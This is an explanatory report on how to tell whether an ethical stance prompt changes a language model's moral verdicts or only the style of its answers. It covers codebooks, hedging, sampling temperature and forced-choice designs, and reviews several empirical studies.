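# Separating verdict changes from stylistic changes under ethical stance prompts

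## What an ethical stance prompt can change

An ethical stance prompt is an instruction for a language model to answer a moral question from a particular ethical standpoint, such as that of a wise advisor or an impartial observer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and they write their answers by making such predictions. People who build or study chatbots write stance prompts in the hope of getting better moral advice from the same model. The answer usually sounds different, but it is harder than it looks to tell whether its conclusion has changed too.

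The wording of these prompts varies. An invented wise-advisor prompt might read, "Answer as a wise advisor would, someone with long experience of people who weighs every side and has no stake in the outcome." *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), a study of how assigned personas affect moral decisions, used an impartial-observer prompt that told models "you are an impartial, third-person observer evaluating the situation from the outside". That prompt doesn't isolate the observer stance, because it also included an instruction to give a judgment that reflected an assigned age, social class, political ideology and personality.

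Developers often put a stance prompt in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. A system prompt can determine nearly everything about an answer. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs over a conversation, used two system prompts for stories about social conflicts. One asked the model to judge whether the narrator was in the wrong and to reply with a single letter, A or B, which left almost no room for style. The other asked for a therapist-like conversation, with questions and no bullet points, and told the model not to offer solutions. It specified the style in detail but never asked for a verdict.

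In this report, the *verdict* is what an answer concludes about who is at fault, whether an act is permissible, or what to do. The *grounds* are the reasons the answer gives for its verdict. *Style* is the answer's length, hedging, tone, layout and choice of words. A *plain prompt* is the same question put to the same model without the stance prompt.

### Where the impartial spectator comes from

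In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, Adam Smith held that we examine our own conduct as we imagine a "fair and impartial spectator" would, dividing ourselves into a judge and a person being judged. *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this spectator must be well informed as well as impartial, because actual onlookers often misjudge us out of ignorance or their own interests. A feeling deserves moral approval if and only if such a spectator would sympathize with it. In *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, Tomczak (2023) proposed that an AI could help play this part. He argued that our inner spectator knows only what we know, whereas a model trained on a much wider range of circumstances could supply what we lack. He also cautioned that the model might feed a society's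 biases back to it, that sympathy requires an understanding of emotion that machines did not have, that users would need to be able to challenge the answers, and that users would remain responsible for the decision.

The Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* rejects the proposal outright. It argues that the spectator's work is a person's own effort to step outside themselves, so a system that gives them a finished judgment can't do that work for them. The essay adds that a system only has to seem wise for people to defer to it.

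That second point matters more for stance prompts, and Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, gives a reason to take it seriously. He is sympathetic to the idea of an impartial AI because a model contains many human standpoints and occupies none of them. But he warns that a model "may appear calm and wise" because its later training favoured a restrained vocabulary for acknowledging all perspectives and recommending compromise. By his account, impartial reasoning and a learned preference for fair-sounding phrases can produce similar prose. If he is right, a stance prompt could make a model use more of this vocabulary without changing its judgment.

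### One dilemma, four answers

Suppose a user writes: "My brother needs £600 to fix the car he drives to work. I have the money, but he never repaid the £400 I lent him last year, so I said no. Was I wrong?" Under the plain prompt, the model replies: "No, you weren't wrong. He hasn't repaid the last loan, and you don't owe him another." The table shows four answers the model might give after a developer adds the wise-advisor prompt. The user's message and all five answers are invented.

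| Compared with the plain answer | Invented answer under the stance prompt |
|---|---|
| Same verdict, same style | "No, you did nothing wrong. He still owes you for the last loan, so you can refuse a new one." |
| Same verdict, new style | "I can hear how much this has weighed on you, and families rarely find money easy to talk about. Perhaps no outsider can see the whole of it. But he has not yet repaid the earlier loan, and on reflection I would hesitate to say that you were wrong to refuse him." |
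| New verdict, same style | "Yes, you were wrong. He needs the car for work, and you could afford to help." |
| New verdict, new style | "I can hear how much this has weighed on you, and families rarely find money easy to talk about. Perhaps no outsider can see the whole of it. But he needs the car to earn his living, and on reflection I would hesitate to say that you were right to refuse him." |

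The style-only answer gives the same verdict as the plain answer, that refusing was acceptable, and the same reason, the unpaid loan. But it is more than three times as long, drops the blunt "No", and adds sympathy and some doubt. A reader would naturally mistake these changes for a sign that the model had reconsidered and reached a more balanced view.

The reader's impression comes from material that the two long answers share. Each has 52 words, and 44 of them are identical and in the same places. Seven of the remaining eight state the ground. The verdict hangs on the last one, "wrong" or "right", which sits near the end of a long sentence behind "hesitate to say". Someone who has only one of these answers to set against the plain one will feel much the same shift in either case, so the feeling can't tell them which case they have. Hedging makes it worse, since "I would hesitate to say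 that you were wrong" sounds like a step away from "you weren't wrong" even though it comes down on the same side. (How much hedging it takes before an answer has no verdict at all is a real difficulty, and the definitions have to deal with it.)

Separating verdict changes from stylistic changes matters because they support different claims. When a prompt changes the verdicts, it changes the advice, and the developer then has to ask whether the new advice is better. If only the style changes, users get the same advice in a form they may trust more, which is probably worse if the advice was bad.

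### What readers follow

There is some direct evidence that most of an answer's effect on readers comes from its verdict. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, ran an online experiment in May 2023 on the footbridge dilemma. Participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, if his body will stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before judging, each participant read a question about sacrificing one person to save five and an answer to it. The answers came from ChatGPT in December 2022, when it sometimes advised for the sacrifice and sometimes against it in reply to questions that differed only in wording.

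The experimenters varied three things independently, which made eight groups. The advice was for or against the sacrifice. It came with ChatGPT's argument, or with the argument cut and the sentence of advice left word for word as it was. And participants learned that the source was ChatGPT, or else "a moral advisor". As preregistered, the analysis kept only those who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice, 1,269 people in all. These are the shares who judged it right to push:

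| Named source | Argument included? | Advice for the sacrifice | Advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Reversing the verdict moved the share by 43 to 59 percentage points. Removing the argument moved it by at most 7, and none of those differences was statistically significant. Participants noticed the arguments. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without, but they followed the advice no more often when it came with an argument. Krügel and colleagues think that people in a dilemma welcome any way out and find reasons for it afterwards.

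The cut removed the grounds for the advice but left the tone of the remaining sentence unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test style itself, although the answers did become much shorter. No group judged the dilemma without advice, so the large gaps measure the difference between two opposite pieces of advice, not the effect of either compared with no advice. With roughly 160 people per group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of several points between argued and bare advice. It also used only one, rather extreme dilemma. Still, it gives little reason to expect readers to judge differently if a stance prompt only supplied richer grounds for the same verdict.

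A later study, Maier, Wong and colleagues' *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), comes closer to comparing styles. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT or another participant, while others got no advice. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, against 64.5 for the human advisors, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. Participants found its advice more convincing and the advisor more trustworthy, by about 0.9 standard deviations on both measures. But when advisors named an amount to donate, the averages were almost the same, at £36.70 from the chatbot and £35.90 from humans. Mean donations were also similar, at £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40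 with no advice, with no significant differences. The advisors differed in more than style, so the study can't isolate the effect of style, but similar verdicts in very different styles were followed by similar donations.

Ratings can also miss a real difference. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and other scenarios with a control chatbot. They rated the two equally likable and convincing. Only the first chatbot changed their judgments, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Asking people how good an answer seemed is therefore a poor way to find out whether it carried a different verdict or influenced them.

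### Style and grounds still affect who gets a hearing

The rest of an answer still matters, because people care how a chatbot talks and advice has no effect on someone who has stopped asking for it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, many users publicly asked for the older GPT-4o back, and *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) notes that some cited GPT-4o's tone and personality. Readers also tend to prefer receptive wording, in which the writer acknowledges the other side before disagreeing with it.

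The reasons an advisor gives also seem to affect which advisor people choose. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed each of them three chatbot advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. The first advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's own values for the opposite option. Participants chose to ask the third advisor 40% of the time, compared with 32% for the first and about 30% for the second. This preference weakened when they chose advisors for new tasks, which included drafting messages and acting on their behalf.

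This is slightly at odds with the footbridge result, where reasons made no detectable difference. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. Park and colleagues asked whom people would consult, while the footbridge participants had no choice of advisor. So a stance prompt that changes no verdicts might still change how many people come back for more advice.

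### Why one model can answer the same question differently twice

Even a real difference in verdict between two answers may come from random sampling rather than the stance prompt. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one at random in proportion to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

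A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the picking is. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. Take the loan dilemma again and suppose, to keep it simple, that at a temperature of 1 the answer begins with "No" 60% of the time and "Yes" 40% of the time. At 0.5 the share of "No" rises to 69%, and at 2 it falls to 55%. At zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, although some services still return varying answers at that setting, because small rounding differences in the hardware can tip a near tie.

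With the 60/40 split, two runs of the same prompt would open with different words 48% of the time. After opening with "Yes", the model will usually go on to give sensible grounds for it, so a verdict that came from a random draw can read like a considered one. Models that write out their reasoning before answering sample that reasoning too, and an early random choice in it can have the same effect.

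Some dilemmas are less evenly balanced than the brother's loan. Maier and colleagues also put the donation decision directly to their chatbot 20 times, and it gave the full £97 to charity every time. The same model suggested donating far less on average when it discussed the decision with participants, so the 20 identical answers show only that the verdict is stable when the question is asked that way. For a closer dilemma like the loan, a single pair of opposite verdicts is weak evidence that a stance prompt changed the answer until someone has measured how often the verdict varies under the same prompt.

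## What counts as a verdict and what counts as style

To measure how often a stance prompt changes the verdict, coders (the people or models who label the answers) have to agree on what each answer's verdict is. A one-line definition isn't enough, because they also need rules for sentences that could count as either verdict or style. Researchers need to set those rules before anyone sees the results, since otherwise they could decide the hard cases in favour of the count they hoped for.

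### Dividing up an answer

To identify an answer's verdict, a coder starts with the act the user asked about. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "focal act" and compares pairs of model answers only on that act. If a man asks whether he was wrong to shout at a noisy neighbour, the verdict is what the answer concludes about the shouting, even if the answer also criticises the neighbour and suggests earplugs. The coder can record the verdict by completing the sentence "On the act the user asked about, this answer concludes that..."

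To record the grounds, the coder lists every consideration the answer gives as a reason for its conclusion, using the coder's own words so that differences in phrasing aren't counted as different grounds. For example, "He hasn't repaid you" and "the earlier loan is still outstanding" are the same ground. "I can hear how much this has weighed on you" isn't a ground unless the answer also uses the user's distress as a reason. Style is everything that could change without changing the completed sentence or the list.

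When style is defined as the remainder, anything that coders overlook in the verdict or the grounds is wrongly counted as style. Some phrases also express both a ground and the verdict. *Morality in the mundane* (2023) studied the reasoning in comments on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, the phrase "low empathy" describes the poster's behaviour and also settles the verdict against them. A coder should list such a phrase as a ground and also count it towards the verdict. If a stance prompt changed it to "you didn't ask how she felt", the ground would be much the same, but the condemnation would have to come from another part of the answer.

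### Verdict scales

The simplest scale has two labels, at fault and not at fault. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses five, adapted from the forum's abbreviations: asker at fault, other party at fault, everyone at fault, no one at fault, and no verdict. "No one at fault" is a real verdict that clears both sides. "No verdict" is for answers that ask for more information or only give advice.

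Other studies define verdicts differently. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) used the same fault labels without "no verdict", so a model had to blame or clear somebody. For a second set of scenarios, it used "good", "wrong" and "acceptable", which rate an act but not the other people involved. A graded rating records how wrong the model judges the act to be, perhaps from 1 to 7, and a scale of recommended action records the next step recommended to the user.

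| Scale | What the coder records | A change that the coder would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way fault | Whether the asker was at fault | Blame spreads from the asker to both parties |
| Five-way fault | Who was at fault, if anyone | "Very wrong" becomes "slightly wrong" |
| Graded rating | How wrong the asker's act was | The other party now shares the blame |
| Recommended action | What the user should do next | The answer stops blaming the user but still tells them to apologise |

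The number of verdict labels affects how many flips a study finds. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from the forum, along with rewritten versions that kept the underlying conflict the same, and counted a flip whenever a model's verdict differed between versions. On the five-way scale, 42% of flips did not change whether the asker was blamed. The share was 72% for GPT-4.1 and 22% for Qwen 2.5. A researcher who used two labels instead of five would miss these flips and might rank the models differently as a result.

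The five-way scale is probably the best main measure for stance prompts. With only two labels, an answer that declines to judge must still get one of them, and labeling it "not at fault" records a verdict that wasn't in the answer. Graded ratings detect smaller changes, but style affects them more. A rater may give a condemnation a lower score for wrongness just because it is gently worded.

### When a hedge changes the conclusion

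Coders will see many hedges, since prompting for someone who "weighs every side" encourages them. A single hedging score doesn't help much in separating verdict from style. *Jagged Judges* (2026), which examines how stable models' positions are under pressure, had a model mark an answer as hedged if it included opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats. That works as a measure of how qualified an answer sounds, but it would probably count "You were wrong, although I understand why you did it" as hedged, even though the verdict is firm.

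What matters is the part of the answer that the hedge weakens. Suppose a user writes: "My sister had been lying to me about her new boyfriend and I was worried, so I read her messages on our shared laptop. Was I wrong?" Under the plain prompt, the model replies: "Yes, you were wrong. Those messages were private." (This dilemma and all the answers to it are invented.)

"You were probably wrong" is a verdict given with reduced confidence, but if confidence drops far enough, the answer no longer gives a verdict. A coder can test for this by adding "but on balance you weren't wrong" to the end of the answer. The addition contradicts "You were probably wrong", so that answer gives a verdict. "There is a case for saying you were wrong" doesn't give one, because the addition is consistent with it. The line from the loan example, "I would hesitate to say that you were wrong to refuse him", is close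 to the border. Adding "but on balance you were wrong" sounds inconsistent, which makes the line a weak acquittal, though two careful coders could disagree about it.

When an answer includes a condition, a coder needs to check it against the facts the user gave. "You were wrong, unless she had agreed that you could read them" would be an ordinary verdict if the user had mentioned that the sister was furious to find out. The message leaves open whether she agreed, but agreement is unlikely, so the verdict stands by default and the condition marks an exception. "If she was in danger you were right, and if she wasn't you were wrong" gives the user a rule and leaves them to work out the verdict from facts that the model doesn't have. This may well be the most useful answer, but a coder shouldn't record it as "at fault" or "not at fault".

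Softened blame is the hardest case to classify. Isley and colleagues took posts from the forum, rewrote each in the third person, and asked a model whether the answers to the two versions reached the same conclusion. In one post, the user had called a friend's political opinion stupid and asked whether that was allowed. One answer said flatly that the user was in the wrong. The other said the user was only "slightly" wrong, for the name-calling, and defended much of their general position. The model judge marked the verdicts as the same, following the researchers' rule that a softened "you are in the wrong" is still that verdict. They acknowledge that a codebook that treated the degree of condemnation as part of the verdict could separate the two answers.

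Their other hard case depends on which act the answer is judging. A girl tackled the user during a game, the fall crushed the user's phone, and the user asked her to pay for it. One answer said the user was in the wrong. The other said it wasn't wrong to "ask Ashley about the phone" but that asking her to pay misplaced the responsibility. Again the judge marked the verdicts as the same, because the user's question was about asking for payment. A reader who gave more weight to the remark that asking about the phone wasn't wrong could reasonably disagree.

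Some answers avoid giving a verdict, and the coding scheme in *BayesBench* lists four ways they do so: answering with a question, hedging without committing, retreating to generalities, and pivoting to solutions. Pivoting to solutions is easy to miss because the answer is so helpful. "Apologise tonight and ask her how things are going" seems to imply that the user did wrong, but people also apologise to keep the peace, so a coder should record the recommended action and leave the fault label at "no verdict".

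A withheld verdict should be counted as a result. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of human and model choices in moral dilemmas, notes that indecision can signal unresolved moral conflict or a need for further thought. The models it tested almost never abstained, even when the task allowed them to. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a dilemma with no instructions, 21% of the answers contained no verdict. A stance prompt that moves an answer from "you were wrong" to "only you can decide" has changed the advice, even if the new answer also sounds kinder.

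### Six answers under three codebooks

The table shows six answers a model might give to the question about the sister's messages after a developer adds a stance prompt. It also shows whether a coder would record each answer's verdict as different from the plain answer's "Yes, you were wrong."

In the two-way codebook, an answer either finds the asker at fault or counts as "not at fault". The five-way codebook uses the fault labels above. The degree codebook covers only the asker and has the labels "wrong", "partly wrong", "wrong on a condition", "not wrong" and "no verdict".

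| Invented answer under the stance prompt | Two-way | Five-way | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think you were probably wrong. Those messages were private." | Same | Same | Same |
| "You were wrong, unless she had agreed that you could read them." | Same | Same | Changed |
| "You were slightly wrong. The messages were private, but you were worried about her." | Same | Same | Changed |
| "You were both wrong. You read private messages, and she lied to you." | Same | Changed | Same |
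| "Only you can weigh her privacy against your worry. What matters now is talking to her." | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| "No, you weren't wrong. She was the one telling lies." | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| **Verdict changes** | **2 of 6** | **3 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

So the same answers give a rate of change of 33%, 50% or 67%, and only the last answer reverses the plain verdict. Someone could truthfully report that the stance prompt changed two thirds of the verdicts, or that it reversed one in six. The degree codebook counts the condition and the softened blame as changes but not the answer that blames both siblings, so it isn't simply a finer version of the five-way codebook.

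A study can avoid most of this by choosing one codebook in advance and counting reversals, shared blame and withheld verdicts separately. It can also record confidence, conditions and degree of blame in their own columns. This is especially important for stance prompts, because we would expect a wise advisor to use words like "probably", "unless" and "slightly". A strict codebook could make such a prompt seem to change many verdicts when it mostly adds qualifications, while a two-way codebook would not record the softening at all.

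### Measuring style

Length is the easiest measure of style, and researchers need it to interpret most of the others. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that the token totals providers report can combine the model's reasoning with its final answer. Counting the words the user sees is safer.

For hedging, van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted confidence markers such as "clearly" and "definitely" and uncertainty markers such as "perhaps" and "seems". If an answer has *C* confidence markers, *U* uncertainty markers and *W* words, its net stance is

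net stance = 100 × (*C* − *U*) / *W*

A positive score means the answer sounds assertive, and a negative score means it sounds tentative. The largest change they report came from retelling a dilemma in the third person, which raised the score by 0.082. That amounts to one extra confidence marker, or one fewer hedge, in about 1,200 words, though they describe it as a substantial shift towards confident language. The change is detectable across thousands of answers, but a reader of one answer would not notice it.

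The formula divides by length because longer answers contain more words of every kind, including hedges. Suppose a plain answer has 2 hedges in 60 words and the stance answer has 6 in 240. The count triples, but the rate falls from 3.3 to 2.5 per 100 words. Rates are less reliable for short answers, since a single "perhaps" in a 15-word answer gives a rate of 6.7. For short answers, it is better to add up the hedges in all the answers under each prompt and divide by their total word count.

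When the outcome is a reader's rating, dividing by length makes no sense. Isley and colleagues instead fitted a line to the differences between paired answers:

Δ*Y* = α + β × Δwords + ε

Here Δ*Y* is the difference in rating, Δwords is the difference in length and ε is the error. The intercept α estimates how much the ratings would differ if the two answers were equally long.

Modal verbs show how assertive the advice is. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, which compares human and model relationship advice, Van Nuenen (2026) counted verbs of obligation ("should", "must", "need to") as a share of all verbs of obligation and possibility ("might", "could", "can"). The share was 0.40 in top-voted Reddit comments and between 0.09 and 0.20 in the models' answers. This measure is hard to classify as style or verdict, though, because "you could apologise" and "you should apologise" differ by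 one word but recommend different things.

Researchers also count words from themed lists, or dictionary categories. Van Nuenen counted therapy words, including "healing", "self-worth" and "boundaries", and found 2.4 per 1,000 tokens in the Reddit comments and 4.7 to 11.0 in the models' answers. Such counts need a baseline from comparable text. Wu and colleagues point out that reassurance may be a stock phrase in one conversation and exactly right in another. They also stress that phrase counts measure only surface language, so a separate check is needed to find out what a model endorsed.

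Ratings of tone can pick up what word lists miss. Isley and colleagues built a score for the receptive wording that readers tend to prefer. A model scored each text from 0 to 4 on ten features, including hedging, acknowledging the other perspective and expressing hostility. The researchers then fitted weights to 2,860 texts that people had already rated, so that the receptiveness of a text is

*R* = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ*f*ᵢ

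where *f*ᵢ is the score on feature *i* and βᵢ is its weight. Hostility had the largest weight, at −0.351, while hedging had +0.107. On texts held out from the fitting, the result correlated with human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.34 for an existing software package. That is a clear improvement, but it still leaves more than three quarters of the variation in human ratings unexplained.

### Judging without prescribing

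Fault and recommended action can vary independently, and van Nuenen's study is the best evidence for scoring them on separate scales. He took 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a forum whose voters reward blunt, decisive advice, and gave the text of each to four small, inexpensive models with no instructions. He compared their answers with the top-voted comment using a "leave ratio", which is the number of words such as "leave", "divorce" and "break up" divided by the total of those and words such as "stay", "communicate" and "forgive".

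In a separate task, the models sorted the posts by topic. For 891 posts, all four chose a category that involved harm. On those posts, the leave ratio was 0.64 for the Reddit comments and 0.39 for the models. The models' ratio was 0.28 on posts that none of them put in a harm category. Classifying a post as involving harm therefore went with somewhat more talk of leaving, but it closed little of the gap between the models and the Reddit comments.

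Van Nuenen puts more emphasis on 153 posts where at least 70% of the qualifying comments used the language of leaving:

| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

He argues that there is a limit to how directive the models will be, however clear the situation is. The table only partly supports this. Every model's ratio rose by 0.14 to 0.20 on the high-consensus posts, so the models did respond to clearer cases. He also selected these posts because their commenters talked about leaving, so the human ratio was bound to be high. The 891 posts are stronger evidence because their selection didn't depend on what the commenters advised.

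He also sorted phrases by how much permission they give the user to act. "You can leave" gives permission explicitly, and "if he doesn't change, consider leaving" gives it conditionally. "You deserve better" affirms the user's worth and "that sounds really hard" offers sympathy, but neither tells the user that they may leave. The ratio of permission phrases to affirming and sympathetic ones was about 5 to 1 in the Reddit comments and roughly 1 to 4 in the models' answers. This matters for coding stance prompts because "you deserve better" sounds like a conclusion but doesn't recommend anything.

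On 500 posts, van Nuenen asked the models to reply as a commenter on the forum would. This prompt shrank the gap between models and humans by 48% on hedging and by 38% on recommending an exit, but widened it by 77% on permission. A single overall score for "change" would have obscured these opposite effects.

All of these measures are word counts, so "don't leave him over this" raises the leave ratio even though it advises against leaving. Two coders checked 50 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs, both saw a clear difference in how far the advice favoured leaving, and they agreed on its direction every time. This supports the broad contrast but doesn't show that any particular answer is labelled correctly. Van Nuenen thinks safety training is the most likely cause of the models' reluctance but can't rule out their training data, and larger models might behave differently. The reluctance isn't necessarily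 a fault, since the forum's commenters hear only one side of the story and never learn whether the person could afford to leave.

### Are verdicts the wrong thing to measure?

Some philosophers would object to this focus on verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one assessed verdicts, while 33 asked for justifications, 23 looked at whether models could weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and only 3 tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. They object partly because reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions, so matching a majority's verdict proves little. They also argue that the usual test cases come with the relevant facts already picked out, which leaves the model only the last and easiest step. They would rather test whether a model stays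 within the range of reasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

Much of this is persuasive as a criticism of using verdicts to test competence. But counting verdict changes doesn't require knowing the right answer. It only measures whether the user received different advice, and the footbridge participants followed the advice whether or not it came with an argument. The objection does expose a problem for a scheme with only two categories, verdict and style. Suppose a stance prompt leads a model to mention that the brother needs his car for work, and the model still concludes that refusing the loan was fine. The verdict hasn't changed, but the new consideration is plainly not a matter of style.

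The sensible response is to score grounds as a third outcome. Coders can compare the two lists and record which considerations the stance prompt added and which it dropped. Weight is harder to read off an answer, but Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, simply asked models to divide 100 points among the considerations they had identified. If the unpaid loan went from 70 points under the plain prompt to 55 under the stance prompt, the model would have moved closer to the brother's side without reaching a new verdict. (Asking for points may itself change how a model answers, so both prompts need the same request.)

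Kilov and colleagues, three of whom wrote *Beyond Verdicts*, also show what a study can miss by scoring only conclusions. They collected responses to moral scenarios from six models and members of the public. In each of two experiments, about 590 people compared these responses in pairs. They judged separately which response was better at noticing the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a clear conclusion and identifying missing information. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how likely each system was to beat the human response.

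When the scenarios came from published work, raters judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than the human response at noticing what mattered about 53% of the time. That fell to about 41% with new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and two other models also did significantly worse than the humans. No model differed significantly from the humans at reaching a clear conclusion in the new scenarios, so a researcher who scored only the conclusions would have missed the difference in what the models noticed.

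The researchers admit that differences in style may have swayed their raters. They had also picked the best human response to each scenario, which made the comparison harder for the models. Style is less of a problem when coders list the grounds in their own words, because raters can compare the lists without seeing the prose. But the lists still record only the reasons the model gave the user, which may not have produced its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers had tested whether they did.

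## Forced-choice questions and what they leave out

A *forced-choice* question requires the model to pick its verdict from a fixed list, which removes much of the trouble with hedges and softened blame. Researchers can then count thousands of verdicts without reading any prose. Much of the research on models' moral judgments uses this method, including some experiments with persona prompts. But the verdict depends partly on how the researcher sets up the question, so a careless design can produce flips unrelated to the stance prompt.

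### One trial, step by step

Take the user who read their sister's messages. A single trial might run like this:

1. The researcher fixes the text of the dilemma, ending with "Was I wrong?", and keeps it word for word the same under both prompts.
2. They add the stance prompt, usually in the system prompt, or leave it out for the plain condition.
3. They write the options, such as "A. You were wrong" and "B. You were not wrong". This decides which verdict changes the trial can detect.
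4. They choose an order for the options, and ideally run the trial in both orders.
5. They tell the model how to reply. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which had models compare pairs of wrongs, told them to "respond with only a number".
6. A program parses the reply, which means turning it into a label. "B" is easy, but "I can't choose between these" matches neither option.
7. The researcher drops the unmatched replies, repeats those trials, or counts them as "no verdict".

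Dropping refusals from the analysis can produce a misleading result. Suppose a model answers "wrong" to 60 of 100 dilemmas under the plain prompt and "not wrong" to the other 40. Under the stance prompt, it declines to judge 30 of the 60 and gives the same answers as before to the other 70 dilemmas. If the researcher drops the refusals, the share of "wrong" verdicts falls from 60% to 43%, and the stance prompt seems to have made the model more lenient, even though no verdict changed from "wrong" to "not wrong".

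Refusals can be common. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. About a fifth of the replies from Llama 2, an older and fairly small model, picked neither case, and some explained that people would die in both. Oh and Demberg thought this was a good response in principle, but they couldn't count it towards the preferences they were measuring.

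Forced-choice questions prevent hedging from hiding a verdict. A model that would have written "I would hesitate to say that you were wrong to refuse him" has to pick an option, so the coder doesn't have to interpret the hedge. But a model that would have told the user "only you can decide" also has to pick an option. The researcher then records a verdict that the model would not have volunteered and cannot distinguish it from a firm one.

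### How much the format changes the verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide the most detailed evidence. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B to assign one of the five fault labels to each of their Reddit dilemmas, then explain the verdict in a paragraph. They ran every original dilemma three times to measure how often a model's verdict changed. GPT-4.1's verdicts differed across the three runs on 3.9% of dilemmas, and DeepSeek's on 13.4%.

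Trivial edits to the dilemmas, such as a new sentence about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about what we would expect from how often the models disagree with themselves. Sentences meant to sway the judgment flipped 10.8%. In one post, a man whose girlfriend got anxious from caffeine asked whether he was wrong to question her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed him when the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of his question.

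Changing the point of view had a larger effect. Retelling the story in the first person without the forum's slang flipped 21.3% of verdicts, and retelling it in the third person flipped 27.3%. The retold versions also used different labels, such as "Main_At_Fault" in place of the forum's abbreviations, so the retelling may not explain all of the flips. It is safer to keep the original narration when testing an impartial-spectator prompt, because retelling the dilemma as a spectator would see it could change the verdict by itself.

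For a separate study of formats, van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 1,200 texts, 100 from the original dilemmas and 100 from each of eleven kinds of rewrite. They tested the same models on these texts in three alternatives to the standard verdict-first format. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, or gave the model the dilemma with no instructions. The table shows how often the verdicts on the 100 original dilemmas differed from those in the standard format.

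| Model | Not unanimous over three identical runs | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Free text, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

With 100 dilemmas per model, these rates could easily be off by several points, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude in the system-prompt column is too wide to be due to chance. The format also affected how often models blamed exactly one side, which they did in 78.8% of verdicts when the instructions were in the system prompt, 71.0% in the standard format and 67.2% when they had to explain first.

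Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that format matters more than anything else they varied is probably too strong. They balanced the 1,200 texts so that each of the four main verdicts, as labeled by GPT-4.1, made up a quarter of them. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party. Those verdicts were by far the most stable, with about 40% changing across the four formats, compared with about 80% of the others. The format study therefore contained far more fragile cases than the rewriting study did, and format probably affects ordinary forum posts less than the table suggests.

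Models that reasoned at length before answering were only slightly less affected by the format. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict in all three structured formats on 67.8% of texts, and on 69.2% with extended thinking switched on. DeepSeek did so on 58.6%, and R1, its reasoning version, on 61.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini was more consistent, at 78.4%, but it has no non-reasoning version to compare it with. Reasoning may have helped so little partly because it often started from a verdict. In 58% of the reasoning texts, the model had taken a side within the first third of its analysis.

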